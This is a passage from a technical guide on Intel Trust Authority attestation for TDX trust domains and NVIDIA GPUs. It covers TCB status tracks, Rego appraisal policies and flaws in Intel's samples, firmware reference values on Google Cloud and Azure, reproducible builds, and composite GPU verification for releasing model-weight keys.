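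A customer can test this. In April 2025, the service began adding some of the platform's raw version numbers to TDX tokens (Intel, 2025). A customer can use these and the original quote to look up the platform's status in both tables and see which one matches the token. The test only works on a machine whose status differs between the two tables, such as one that has missed the latest recovery.

If the service uses the early track, a cloud company cannot hide a late patch from it in the way Beekman described, because the service obtains the tables itself. This is an advantage over a verifier that depends on the host's cache. With the early track, Intel Trust Authority may also report a machine as OutOfDate on the same day that another verifier, using the default table, reports it as UpToDate, and each would be correct by its own table.

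### Setting an age limit

A relying party that accepts only UpToDate would lose access to many machines after each recovery. Intel suggests also looking at the platform's TCB date. In plain words, such a rule could be:

`accept if status = UpToDate`

`or if status = OutOfDate and today − TCB date < 210 days`

Suppose a trust domain runs on a Xeon 6 processor with E-cores, which recoveries 19, 20 and 21 all cover. The host has installed everything for recovery 20, so its TCB date is 12 August 2025. On 10 February 2026, recovery 21 makes the host OutOfDate. Its TCB date is 182 days old by then, so the host passes the rule for another 28 days and fails it from 10 March.

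The limit has to be this long because the TCB date marks when Intel certified the level, not when a newer level replaced it. A 30-day limit would have refused this host on the first day instead of giving it a month's grace. Intel uses seven months in its sample, about a month longer than the interval between recoveries on a twice-yearly schedule.

Recoveries do not arrive that regularly, though. Number 20 came only 91 days after number 19, so a host that skipped number 20 would have kept its access until 9 December 2025, 119 days after Intel published the fixes. The same rule gives 28 days of grace in the other case.

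A customer who wants a fixed grace period can use another of Intel's samples, which sets a minimum TCB date. The customer would raise that date by hand 30 days after each recovery, so this method depends on someone remembering to do it.

Intel's seven-month sample is also looser than the rule above. It accepts all four statuses for platforms with current patches, and it accepts any status if the date is recent enough. According to a comment in the code, both conditions must hold, but the code requires only one.

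These limits matter little on the standard track, where the example host would remain UpToDate until February 2027 and the rule would never check the host's date.

### When Intel stops servicing a processor

The tables also mark processors for which Intel has ended regular security updates. According to its notice on end-of-servicing dates, Intel adds the identifier INTEL-DOC-10000 to a processor's table at the next recovery after those updates end. Intel may still sell updates for the processor, so a relying party should ask the host whether it buys them.

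A second identifier, INTEL-DOC-10001, applies once Intel's servicing of the processor ends completely. Intel then stops checking the product for vulnerabilities, and no patch can return a platform with this identifier to UpToDate or any similar status, even though the machine may work as well as before.

With the early track or the newest evaluation number, both identifiers appear only at the first recovery after the relevant date. Between the end of servicing and that recovery, a platform can remain UpToDate even though Intel has stopped looking for flaws in it. A relying party should therefore track the dates for the processors it depends on.

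### Errors in Intel's tables and software

In 2025, the early table for recovery 19 wrongly required new microcode to be loaded by the BIOS for one advisory, when loading it through the operating system should have been enough. Hosts that had fixed the flaw through the operating system, which was easier, could not get the best status they were entitled to. Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, called this "over-enforcing" and blamed an oversight in Intel's mid-May update.

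Intel planned to correct the error for some of the processors on 8 August, almost three months after it began, and for the others later. Hosts also had to fetch new PCK certificates, and anyone with a cache had to refresh it. The mistake put availability at risk, since a strict relying party would have refused safe machines, but it did not make unsafe machines look safe. Switching to another verifier would not have helped if that verifier used the same table.

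A second error affected the list of security advisories that explains a poor status. With recovery 18, in November 2024, Intel found that the Quote Verification Library, the part of DCAP that checks quotes, omitted advisories about the TDX module. A verifier might list five advisories when it should have listed seven. Intel reported the same fault with recovery 20 in August 2025, and stressed that the status and the TCB date were still correct.

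As a temporary remedy, Intel copied the missing identifiers into another part of the table. This did not help when only the TDX module was out of date, as on a host that has missed only recovery 21. The omission matters to customers who refuse particular advisories, because their rule cannot match a missing identifier. Intel has not said in its notices on the fault whether it affected Intel Trust Authority.

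Intel fixed the library in DCAP 1.24, in late 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory about a flaw that caused versions 1.14 to 1.23 of the library to omit "security-relevant information". This is probably the same flaw, since it was also fixed in 1.24, but Intel does not connect the two.

On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed a more serious flaw in versions 1.20 to 1.24 of the library. Intel scores it 8.9 out of 10 and says an attacker could exploit it over a network without logging in. Customers who had moved to 1.24 to get complete advisory lists therefore had to update again, to 1.25.

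Verification software not written by Intel has had flaws too. NVD's *CVE-2026-22696 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in the dcap-qvl library. Before version 0.3.9, the library did not check the signature on Intel's description of the genuine quoting enclave, so an attacker could forge that description and make the library accept a quoting enclave that Intel had not written. This would defeat the rest of the check. Customers who verify quotes themselves control the track and the table, but they also have to keep their verification software patched.

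## How does a customer set the rules, and where do the expected measurements come from?

The age limit on patches is one rule in an appraisal policy, a set of tests that the customer writes and Intel Trust Authority applies to the claims. The policy can also contain the measurements of software the customer has approved. In the key-release example, the key service compared the measurements itself, which doesn't require a policy. A policy is more useful to an organisation with many key services, because the organisation can change the approved values in one place.

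Both methods need reference values to compare with. The customer can produce some of them, but others come from Intel or from the cloud company whose machine is being checked.

### A short policy for a trust domain

Customers write policies in Rego, the rule language of an open-source program called Open Policy Agent. A policy either matches or does not. Intel released the current format, version 2, as a preview in June 2024 and made it generally available that September. A version 1 policy covers one kind of evidence, while a version 2 policy can cover several, such as evidence from a trust domain and from its GPUs.

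The policy below would suit the model company from the earlier example. It assumes a machine on Google Cloud that boots from a single packed file, as in the CENSUS test, so RTMR1 covers both the kernel and its startup settings.

```
import rego.v1

default match := false

match if {
    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd == "<approved MRTD>"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr1 == "<approved RTMR1>"
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
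    input.tdx.attester_tcb_status == "UpToDate"
}

exportOnMatch := {
    "model_release": "2026-11"
}
```

- `import rego.v1` turns on the current Rego syntax, including the word `if`.
- `default match := false` gives the result whenever the conditions further down do not all hold.
- `match if` opens the rule that decides the result for the whole policy. Every line between its braces must be true.
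- The `tdx_mrtd` line tests the virtual firmware. `input` is the full set of claims, and `tdx` is the group of claims about the trust domain.
- The `tdx_rtmr1` line tests the kernel and the startup settings. With a dm-verity hash in those settings, it also covers the application's disk.
- The `tdx_is_debuggable` line rejects a trust domain in debug mode.
- The `attester_tcb_status` line accepts only fully patched platforms. The company could put an age limit here instead.
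- `exportOnMatch` adds a claim of the company's own to the token if the policy matches. A similar keyword, `export`, adds the claim whether or not it matches.

Intel warns against exporting plaintext secrets this way, because any administrator of the customer's account can read the policy. Intel's documentation also capitalizes the keyword in three different ways. Rego is case-sensitive, so a customer should confirm that the exported claim appears in the token.

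The policy does not test MRSEAM, the measurement of the TDX module. Intel's 2026 list of claims that a policy can use omits MRSEAM, although most of Intel's version 2 samples for trust domains test it. The list may be out of date, since it also omits every GPU claim. It omits the report data too, so the key service should plan to check the public key itself.

A customer can store up to ten policies per subscription and apply up to ten in one request, either by attaching them to an API key or by naming them in the request. An organisation with more than ten workloads would have to put the rules for several of them in one policy. It can do this by writing several `match` rules, because Rego treats rules with the same name as alternatives.

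### Detecting a changed policy

The customer's administrators can edit a policy at any time without changing its ID, so a key service that recognises a policy only by its ID would accept a weakened version. Intel's *Relying party integration guide* (2023) suggests that a relying party that needs more assurance fetch the stored policy and check its hash. Fetching the policy requires an administrator's API key, and anyone who stole that key could compromise the customer's entire configuration.

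Version 2 seems to offer a safer way to check a policy. The service hashes each policy on upload and puts the hash in the token beside the policy's ID. A key service can save the hash of the approved policy and compare it with the hash in each token, without holding an administrator's key.

Customers can also sign a policy with their own private key before they upload it. Intel's *Policy signing tool* packages the policy as a signed JSON Web Token. Anyone who later downloads the policy can then confirm that nobody, including Intel, has altered the text. The signature does not prove that Intel's policy engine applied that text correctly.

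### How a policy fails without notice

If the cloud company runs its own image, the RTMR1 line is false and the policy does not match. By default, Intel Trust Authority still issues a signed token and lists the policy's ID under `policy_ids_unmatched`. A key service that checked the signature and expiry time but not this list would release the key.

In April 2024 Intel added an option called PolicyMustMatch. If a request sets it to true, the service issues a token only when every policy in the request matches. The default is false.

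This option is reliable when the relying party sends the request. In the passport model, the software in the trust domain sends it, and the cloud company may have replaced that software. The replacement could leave the option out. It could also name a more lenient policy, because policies named in a request replace those attached to the API key.

The key service should therefore look for its own policy's ID and hash among the matched policies, whatever options the request used. Checking that no policies are listed as unmatched is not enough because, according to Intel, a token evaluated only against the built-in default policy contains neither list.

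Mistakes in the policy can also let a machine pass when it should fail. If a policy has a `match` rule, any rule that `match` does not refer to has no effect. A customer who writes a separate rule for GPUs but forgets to refer to it in `match` therefore has no GPU check. If the customer adds a second `match` block as an extra requirement, a machine can pass by satisfying either block.

A policy can also go wrong by referring to a claim that does not exist. In Rego, such a claim has no value, and `not` turns that into true. The line `not input.tdx.tdx_is_debugable`, with one "g" missing, would be true for every machine unless Intel's validation caught the error on upload. With `== false`, as in the policy above, the same misspelling would make the policy reject every machine, and the customer would soon notice.

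### Errors in Intel's sample policies

Intel publishes a version 2 sample for trust domains that cannot work. It contains this line:

`"tdx.tdx_mrseam" == "123abc"`

Rego treats anything in double quotes as plain text, so the line compares the name of the claim with the expected hash. That comparison is always false, and the policy can never match. The lines for the module's signer and for debug mode have the same error. Without the quotation marks on the left, each line would test the claim's value.

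The sample also checks the TDX module's version incorrectly. It defines `seamsvn := [2,3]`, apparently to accept versions 2 and 3, and then looks up the machine's version in that list. But Rego looks up array elements by position, counting from zero, so the test accepts versions 0 and 1 and rejects 2 and 3. Curly brackets, which create a set, would fix this. The numbers are also old; the module version in Intel's 2026 sample token is 263. The sample is also missing a comma between two exported claims, so the service would probably refuse the policy on upload.

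A sample policy for a single NVIDIA GPU requires the claim that the GPU's measurements match to be false and the number of mismatched measurements to be zero. Only a contradictory result could pass, because a GPU with matching measurements fails the first test and one with any mismatch fails the second. This is almost certainly a mistake, since another sample on the same page requires the claim to be true. If a customer tried to fix the policy by deleting the second test, it would accept only GPUs with wrong measurements.

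Both samples are still in Intel's documentation, although Intel has apparently since revised the page to cover its newer GPU format. Intel's older version 1 guide, *Attestation policies* (2024), has a similar problem. Its sample for trust domains checks for a patch status of "OK", a status Intel does not define.

As printed, these samples are too strict. But under the default setting the client still gets a token, so a customer who checks only that a token arrives would think the policy works. A better test is to run an approved machine and one that is deliberately misconfigured, for example in debug mode, and see which list the policy's ID appears in for each. Intel also offers a Policy Builder, which generates the Rego for simple rules from a file of claims and values. Customers still have to write more complex policies by hand.

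### Where reference values come from

Intel suggests that customers build a virtual machine, collect evidence from it and use the measurements as reference values. This detects later changes but does not show that the first machine was sound. If the cloud company had already altered the firmware, the altered firmware's hash would become the approved value.

A value from the software's publisher has a similar weakness. A vendor can supply the reference value of a malicious program, as noted in slides from FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference. A customer who compares hashes can then confirm who supplied the program but not what it does. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, and therefore the same hash. The customer can then read the source, or pay someone to, and know that the machine is running that code.

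### Google's published firmware values

Google publishes a signed file, called a launch endorsement, for its firmware releases. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes how to use one with a trust domain:

1. Read MRTD from the quote and download the endorsement that Google stores under that value.
2. Verify the signature on the endorsement against Google's root certificate.
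3. Check that MRTD is among the signed values. One firmware release can have several, for machines with different amounts of memory.
4. Download the firmware file and check that its hash matches the one in the endorsement.

Because the search starts from the machine's own MRTD, an old release passes as long as its endorsement is still available. The endorsement also contains a security version number, so a customer can exclude old firmware by setting a minimum version.

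Since June 2025, customers of Intel Trust Authority have been able to use Google's MRTD values in their policies, and Intel updates these values automatically. Google upgrades the virtual firmware when a machine resets, so a customer who had approved only one MRTD might find that a restarted machine could no longer get its key. Automatic updates help avoid this problem, but they also let Google add an approved value before the customer has looked at the new firmware.

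Intel Trust Authority also compares the machine's MRTD with values that the cloud companies publish, and reports the result in a claim called `cvm_compliance_status`. The expected results are `gcp_compliant_cvm`, `azure_compliant_cvm` and `not_provided`, and the sample token from 2026 has `not_provided`. Intel does not list the claim as usable in a policy, so the key service would have to read it from the token. A compliant result means that the cloud company recognises the firmware, but it does not show whose operating system or application is running.

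Google has a larger role in Confidential Space, its product for running a container on data from several owners. There, Intel Trust Authority applies a policy that the customer cannot see, comparing the firmware and operating system image with values from Google. Intel (2025) said that during Google's preview, a machine that failed this comparison would still get a token, but the claim for the software's name would read "GCE" instead of "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE". Intel planned to withhold the token once the preview ended.

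Using Intel's service for Confidential Space removes Google's verifier from the trust boundary. The reference values and firmware still come from Google, so Intel's claim that the service removes Google from the boundary is only partly true.

NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Confidential Space with TDX and Intel Trust Authority and found no major vulnerabilities in its design or implementation. The review is better evidence of how the reviewed version behaves than a matching hash is, but a customer has to decide how far the findings still apply after each update.

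### Azure's values

On Azure, a customer tests MRTD to verify the paravisor, the Microsoft layer that provides the virtual TPM. Intel gives a sample policy that does this and also tests one of the virtual TPM's registers to verify the virtual firmware.

Intel's statements about who supplies the Azure values are inconsistent. In its March 2025 release notes, Intel promised reference values from both Google and Azure. Four months later, Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) offered imported values only for Google Cloud, so Azure customers had to collect MRTD from a machine they trusted. By June 2026, Intel described `cvm_compliance_status` as a comparison with values from both companies.

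Microsoft may have since begun publishing values. An Azure customer can check by requesting a token and looking for `azure_compliant_cvm`. If the result is `not_provided`, the customer still has to record a hash from a machine that Microsoft started.

### Trust Domain Integrity and the kernel

Trust Domain Integrity is a ready-made set of checks from the firmware to the kernel. The customer supplies reference values, and the service returns the results for the customer's policy to test. The checks work on Azure and Google Cloud and became generally available in June 2025.

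The service checks the machine's event log against the RTMRs on Google Cloud and against the virtual TPM's registers on Azure. The customer can then check the kernel in either of two ways:

| Method | Values the customer needs | What it establishes about the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | MRTD | It has a signature that the firmware accepts |
| Measured boot | MRTD and a hash of each approved kernel | It is one of the exact kernels the customer approved |

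Secure boot is easier to maintain, because a new kernel with a valid signature passes without a policy change. But an old kernel with a known flaw may pass too. Measured boot excludes the old kernel but requires a new expected value for every kernel update. Intel says cloud providers do not supply kernel measurements, so customers have to collect them.

Customers can get the expected measurements from a running machine with Intel's command-line tool. Calculating them before the machine starts is better, because they then come from files the customer has chosen. CENSUS predicted RTMR1 this way for its packed Ubuntu image.

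RTMR0 is harder to predict. In *Open source OVMF binaries*, a thread on Google's customer forum, a Google engineer said that the firmware records a description of the machine's memory in this register, so its value changes with the size of the machine. A customer who wants to test RTMR0 will therefore probably need separate values for different machine sizes. At the time of the thread, Google made no specific guarantees about the RTMRs.

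Intel's walkthrough for Google Cloud also switches off the service's nonce in its command for requesting a token, without explaining why. A customer who copied that command into a production system would lose the nonce's protection against replayed quotes.

### Which components can outsiders rebuild?

Of the quoting enclave, the TDX module and Google's firmware, CENSUS was able to rebuild only the enclave in April 2025.

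The enclave's build depends on a tightly controlled set of tools. Intel supplies the build instructions and a script that compares the result with its own signed copy. CENSUS found one weakness in the build script, which reuses an old build environment if one is already on the computer. This can change the result, so anyone repeating the test should start from a clean environment.

CENSUS was probably too pessimistic about the TDX module. Intel lists source code for the module, "including instructions for reproducible build", dated August 2022. Intel says in its public code repository, *tdx-module*, that a user who follows the instructions for a release can create a file identical to the official one.

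*Reproducibility of MRSEAM for Intel TDX* (a-s-m-asadujjaman, 2024) reported that the build requires a date, a build number and an update version that software inside a trust domain cannot read. A customer could therefore see MRSEAM in a quote and not know which build to reproduce.

A customer may be able to get around this, because Intel publishes the signed module for every release. The customer could look for the module whose hash equals MRSEAM and then follow the instructions for that release. The Google engineer on the forum thought the signed file should contain the value but had not tried it. The gap in documentation has therefore closed, though it may never have been as wide as CENSUS thought. Neither Intel nor the engineer cites an outsider who has rebuilt the module and matched MRSEAM.

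Google's firmware is still closed. When asked on the forum whether Google publishes the code in a form that others can reproduce, the engineer answered "Not currently". The firmware is Google's own version of EDK2, an open-source toolkit, and the engineer said that updates to EDK2 or the build tools can stop a build from being reproducible.

*Transparency has value*, an essay by the main developer of Google's firmware verification tool, makes the same argument. It favours trustworthy records from the build service that link each finished file to its source code, even if customers do not fully trust the people who run that service. Such records would help, but a customer would still need access to the source to learn what the firmware does. The essay notes that Project Oak has a reproducible build for its own, separate firmware, so reproducible builds are achievable for at least some firmware.

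Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial with sample output from February 2026, still relies on Google's signature for the firmware. It adds two checks that link a quote to a physical machine in Google's records and to the customer's virtual machine. These checks help protect against someone substituting a quote from another machine, but they do not show what the firmware does.

### How much the cloud company still decides

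The table shows who supplies each expected value for a trust domain on Google Cloud.

| Component | Source of the expected value | Can an outsider derive it from source code? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting enclave | Intel | Yes; CENSUS matched one version |
| TDX module | Intel | Intel says so, but cites no outside match |
| Virtual firmware (MRTD) | Google | No |
| Kernel and startup settings (RTMR1) | Customer | Yes, if the customer builds them reproducibly |
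| Application | Customer | Yes, if the customer builds it reproducibly |

Google supplies the expected value only for the firmware, but the customer's own values depend on that firmware. The firmware loads the kernel and records the kernel's hash in RTMR1. Malicious firmware could load a different kernel and record the approved kernel's hash. The policy's RTMR1 check would then pass, and the key service would release the model's key to software the company never approved. On Azure, customers depend on Microsoft's paravisor in a similar way.

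The published values limit what Google can do. If a customer approves one MRTD and does not accept automatic updates, any change Google makes to the firmware will cause the check to fail. The customer can also keep the endorsement and the firmware file as evidence of what Google signed. The engineer also said on the forum that because Google signs its releases, customers know that the releases have passed its internal controls and are not one-off versions made for a targeted attack. This helps protect against a rogue administrator or an intruder, but it does not help a customer who distrusts Google as a company, because Google controls both the firmware and the signature.

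Comparing the hashes correctly does not let Intel Trust Authority solve this problem. CENSUS concluded that without the source code, a customer has to either trust the firmware without checking it or reverse engineer it. The engineer said that Google could do more if enough customers asked, and that customers should tell their sales representative if the closed firmware was a reason not to buy.

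## Who checks the NVIDIA GPUs?

The model company's software does most of its computation on GPUs. After the key service releases the key, the trust domain decrypts the weights and sends them to those GPUs. A GPU without working protection could therefore expose the weights even if the trust domain is secure.

NVIDIA normally checks the GPUs. Intel Trust Authority sends the GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which NVIDIA hosts, and puts the result in the same token as its own findings about the trust domain. Intel (2026) describes Intel Trust Authority and NRAS as "two independent verifiers".

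### One composite request in order

A composite request for a trust domain with GPUs works like this:

1. The client in the trust domain collects a TDX quote in the usual way.
2. The client asks the NVIDIA driver for a signed report from each GPU, along with the GPU's certificates.
3. The client sends the quote and the GPU reports to Intel in one request.
4. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NRAS.
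5. NRAS checks the signatures and certificates and compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). One covers the driver version and another the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.
6. NVIDIA returns its own signed token, with an overall result and the details for each GPU.
7. Intel checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's token, copies the claims into its own token under the name `nvgpu`, and signs the whole.

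The two verifiers are independent in the sense that each checks different hardware. Intel does not repeat NVIDIA's comparison, so a mistake by NVIDIA in step 5 would reach the key service with Intel's signature on it.

NVIDIA can also change what counts as a pass. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, a list of changes to NRAS, a GPU with a pre-release driver used to pass even though NVIDIA had put the certificate for that driver's reference values on hold. Since December 2024, a client has had to request this exception. Intel made its H100 support generally available in September 2024, so the composite tokens it issued in the first few months followed the looser rule.

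NVIDIA's signature does not appear in the final token. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, described a composite token that would contain separate CPU and GPU tokens, but in Intel's 2026 sample the GPU part consists of ordinary claims and a hash for each GPU. A key service therefore has to trust that Intel copied NVIDIA's result correctly. A customer who wants to check NVIDIA's signature can call NRAS directly, as CENSUS did in its tests.

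Intel also accepts requests with GPU evidence alone but warns that attesting only the GPU does not give complete protection. The GPU depends on the trust domain to set up the encrypted channel between them and to control what passes through it.

### The local verifier

Intel can also check GPU reports with a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier instead of sending them to NRAS. The comparison in step 5 then happens outside NVIDIA's cloud.

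The local verifier replaces only NRAS, so it still needs data from NVIDIA's other two attestation services. It compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from the RIM service, and it uses a certificate status service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's certificate.

The main benefit of the local verifier is that attestation can continue during an outage of the NRAS interface. The customer still relies on NVIDIA to say which firmware is genuine. Intel says the local verifier does not yet handle errors the same way NRAS does. Its GPU guide does not explain how a customer would turn on the local verifier, or how a key service could tell from a token which verifier Intel used.

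### Limits at the end of 2026

Intel lists two GPUs as supported, the H100 from NVIDIA's Hopper generation and the B200 from the newer Blackwell generation. Its client software also accepts the H200 and B100, and Intel says that other types may work but that it has not verified them.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential computing reference design also list the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell GPU. Google began a preview of confidential machines with this GPU in June 2026, but they use AMD processors, so their customers would have no TDX quote to combine with the GPU evidence even if Intel added support for the GPU.

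One request can cover up to eight GPUs. A job that runs on several servers therefore needs a separate request for each trust domain, and the key service has to check several tokens.

Intel is retiring the request format for a single GPU, which uses the fields `evidence`, `certificate` and `gpu_nonce`. Customers should now use `evidence_list`, even for one GPU. The change also affects policies, because the new token puts each GPU's claims under a heading such as `GPU-0`. A policy that checks `input.nvgpu.secboot == true` would stop matching because the claim is no longer at that path.

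Intel confusingly calls the new format "NRAS V3" in its GPU guide and "V4 EAT" in its policy guide. NVIDIA numbers its interfaces and its sets of claims separately. Version 3 of the interface introduced version 2.0 of the claims, and version 4 can return version 2.0 or 3.0 of the claims. A customer should write the policy from a real token rather than from a version number.

If NRAS is down or too slow, Intel returns an error and no token, even when the trust domain has passed. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the client then has to start again. Intel recommends that clients retry automatically and that production systems supply an API key for NRAS, because without one NVIDIA does not guarantee availability and may limit the number of requests. Composite requests need both companies' services to be working, so the 99.95% uptime that Rao gave for Intel's service is not a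 safe estimate for them.

### A good GPU and a failing one

Intel can still issue a token when a GPU fails the comparison. Intel's documentation gives a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in which GPU-0 passes and GPU-1 fails. The table omits the prefixes `x-nvidia-` and `x-nvidia-gpu-` from the claim names.

| Claim | GPU-0 | GPU-1 | Would testing it reject GPU-1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel`, the GPU model | GB100 | GB100 | No |
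| `ueid`, the device's own identifier | One value | Another value | Only if the policy lists approved devices |
| `secboot`, secure boot | true | true | No |
| `dbgstat`, debug status | disabled | disabled | No |
| `arch-check` and `vbios-index-no-conflict` | true | true | No |
| `attestation-warning` | null | null | No |
| Report parsed, signature verified, nonce and firmware ID matched | true | true | No |
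| Certificates for the report and both RIMs | valid, not revoked | valid, not revoked | No |
| Both RIMs correctly formed, signed and containing measurements | true | true | No |
| `driver-version` | 590.48.01 | 590.48.01 | No |
| `vbios-version` | 97.00.D9.00.35 | 97.00.D9.00.35 | No |
| `driver-rim-version-match` | true | false | Yes |
| `vbios-rim-version-match` | true | false | Yes |
| `measres`, the comparison of measurements | success | comparison-fail | Yes |

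According to these claims, GPU-1 is a real NVIDIA device that signed a fresh report, but its measurements do not match NVIDIA's reference values. A policy that checked only signatures and certificates would accept this GPU.

In the sample, both GPUs report the same driver and VBIOS versions, yet only GPU-1's versions fail to match the RIMs. Intel may have introduced this inconsistency by editing three claims in a good token. A policy that compared only the version numbers would accept both GPUs.

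The simplest line that catches the failure tests the overall result, which is false if any GPU fails:

`input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true`

All of Intel's sample policies for the new format include this line, so all would reject the pair. Some depend on it completely. Intel describes one sample as requiring all measurements to match on every GPU, but its tests for individual GPUs check only that the report was readable and correctly signed. If a customer adapted that policy by deleting the overall test, so as to keep using a server with one faulty GPU, the policy would no longer check any GPU's measurements.

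### What the policy must add

Intel's samples don't check how many GPUs the token covers. If the model company rents eight GPUs and the token describes only seven good ones, the overall result is true and every GPU in the list passes, even though the company has learned nothing about the eighth.

The company could add these lines inside the `match` block of its earlier policy:

```
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
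    count({id | id := input.nvgpu.claim_details[_].ueid}) == 8
    every gpu in object.keys(input.nvgpu.claim_details) {
        input.nvgpu.claim_details[gpu].measres == "success"
        input.nvgpu.claim_details[gpu].dbgstat == "disabled"
        input.nvgpu.claim_details[gpu].hwmodel == "GB100"
    }
```

- The `count` line collects the device identifiers and requires eight different ones. Counting the entries would be simpler, but a client might list the same GPU twice, and Intel does not say whether the service rejects duplicates.
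- The `every` line applies the three tests inside its braces to each GPU.
- The `measres` line repeats part of the overall test, so the policy still checks measurements if someone later removes the first line.
- The `dbgstat` line rejects a GPU in debug mode. Intel's samples for the new format leave this out.
- The `hwmodel` line rejects a different type of GPU from the one the company approved.

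The company must also keep the policy's lines about the trust domain. Most of the samples in Intel's GPU guide test only GPU claims, and Intel says they are fragments for customers to combine. Used alone, one of these samples would match a token for genuine GPUs in a machine with no trust domain.

Even with these additions, the policy cannot cover a GPU's full state. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes a developer mode in which a GPU behaves as if it were confidential but has its security protections off. Intel does not say whether `dbgstat` detects this mode. CENSUS also found that its GPUs had to enter a "ready" state after each restart before they would accept work, and that the GPU report did not include this state. CENSUS had its server software check both the mode and the ready state before requesting GPU attestation, and the model company's software could do the same.

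### What ties a GPU to the right trust domain?

A token can contain good results for a trust domain and eight GPUs without showing that the GPUs belong to that trust domain. In Intel's composite sample, the data attached to the TDX quote includes a nonce and a public key but doesn't identify a GPU, and the GPU claims include a device identifier and a nonce but don't identify the trust domain.

Using the same nonce for the quote and the GPU reports would show only that they were generated for the same request. An attacker who controls the client could take a quote from one machine and GPU reports from another, and submit them together.

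An encrypted channel connects the GPU to the driver inside the trust domain. When the driver starts, it and the GPU use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating devices, to agree on secret keys. They derive separate keys for different purposes and for each direction of traffic. CENSUS counted 112 key slots in the H100's driver, of which the tested configuration used 44. Data passes through memory that the host can read, but it is encrypted and checked for changes. If the cloud company swapped in another GPU, that GPU would not have the keys.

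The key service cannot verify this channel from the token, so it has to rely on the software in the trust domain. If the approved software collects reports from the same GPUs it sends the weights to, the attestation results for the trust domain and the GPUs apply to the same system. The trust domain's measurements show whether that software is running, which is another reason GPU evidence means little without them.

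Intel's design also allows the GPU to be in a different server from the trust domain. The driver must then run on the GPU's server, so the trust domain's measurements do not cover it. The customer would need separate evidence about that server.

### Why the processor side has to check the driver

The encrypted channel is only as trustworthy as the driver that sets it up. A malicious driver could agree on keys with the GPU and then leak them, or send the weights somewhere else.

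CENSUS explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses (settings fixed in the hardware) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver program in the trust domain's kernel. An altered driver could therefore load genuine firmware, and the GPU would still produce a perfect report. Claims such as `driver-rim-version-match` give the false impression that NVIDIA has checked the driver.

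The customer therefore has to check the driver the same way as the rest of the software in the trust domain, for example with dm-verity. CENSUS also suggests Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which records hashes of files as the system uses them.

It is safer for the customer to build the driver into the image than to install it after the kernel has started, because RTMR1 does not cover a package that arrives later unless a measured script checks the package's hash. CENSUS used a script that installed the driver when the machine first started, which is convenient for a test. CENSUS also found a practical reason to pin the driver version. Driver 565 crashed the kernel, while NVIDIA's deployment guide called for 550.

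### The links between GPUs

A large model may not fit on one GPU, so several GPUs run it together and exchange data. In many servers, the data travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through chips called NVSwitches.

NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide has a separate procedure for NVSwitches, and NRAS has a separate interface for them. Intel's GPU guide mentions no evidence from switches, so a composite token for eight GPUs does not show whether the switches between them are genuine or correctly configured. A customer whose GPUs share data through NVSwitches should attest the switches with NVIDIA's tools before releasing the key.

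### Does it work on Google Cloud?

In April 2025, CENSUS reported that Intel's composite method was "not functional" on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS had to connect the TDX and GPU checks itself. Its client first verified the TDX quote, then requested the GPU check over an encrypted connection that the server's certificate tied to that quote. The server generated a new nonce, obtained a GPU token through NVIDIA's tools and returned the token to the client. The client checked the token against its own policy and uploaded the workload over the same connection.

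This method works without Intel's composite service, and the client gets NVIDIA's result directly. It depends on the server's software to choose the GPU nonce and collect the evidence. The client can trust that software to do so only because the client has already checked the server's measurements.

Neither Intel nor Google has clearly said that the composite method now works there:

- In July 2025, Google Cloud announced support for Intel Trust Authority on its C3 machines. The H100 machines that CENSUS tested belong to a different family, A3.
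- In May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*, a new image added support for Intel's service as a verifier.
- In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced general availability of Intel Trust Authority for Confidential Space and of Hopper GPUs for Confidential Space. They presented these as two separate features and did not say that Intel's service would check the GPUs.
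- Also in June 2026, Intel wrote that it supports GPU attestation on premises and with "certain" cloud providers, which it did not name.

Intel's May 2025 guide to Confidential Space lists evidence from TDX, the TPM and event logs, but none from GPUs. Google's verifier does report GPU claims in Confidential Space, but only for a single H100.

The compatibility problem may be gone, since more than a year has passed and Intel has rewritten its GPU support. But a customer on Google Cloud should run a composite request on the exact machine type before designing a system around it. If the request fails, the customer can follow CENSUS's method. For Confidential Space, the customer could use Google's GPU claims instead, but that would mean relying on the cloud provider's verifier again.

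### A proposed common format

Employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a standard way to report composite results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token for trust domains with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. Several verifiers could issue it, so a key service could switch verifiers, or require results from two, without new code for each one.

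The latest version dates from July 2026 and expires in January 2027 unless renewed. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not adopted it as a standard.

The proposed token has a section for the trust domain, one for the guest operating system and one for each GPU. Each section has its own status, and an overall status summarises them. The currently preferred option is to make the overall status equal to the worst individual one, but a note in the draft shows that this is not settled. The token also carries a public key that the key service can use to encrypt its secret.

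The draft takes an "all-or-nothing" approach, in which a key service should release a secret only if every component is trusted and all of them are bound together. The `ear_all_submods_bound` claim reports whether the components are bound as true, false or unknown. It is optional, and the draft does not specify how a verifier should prove the binding. Intel's current sample has no such claim. A key service would have to reject a token in which the claim is missing or unknown.

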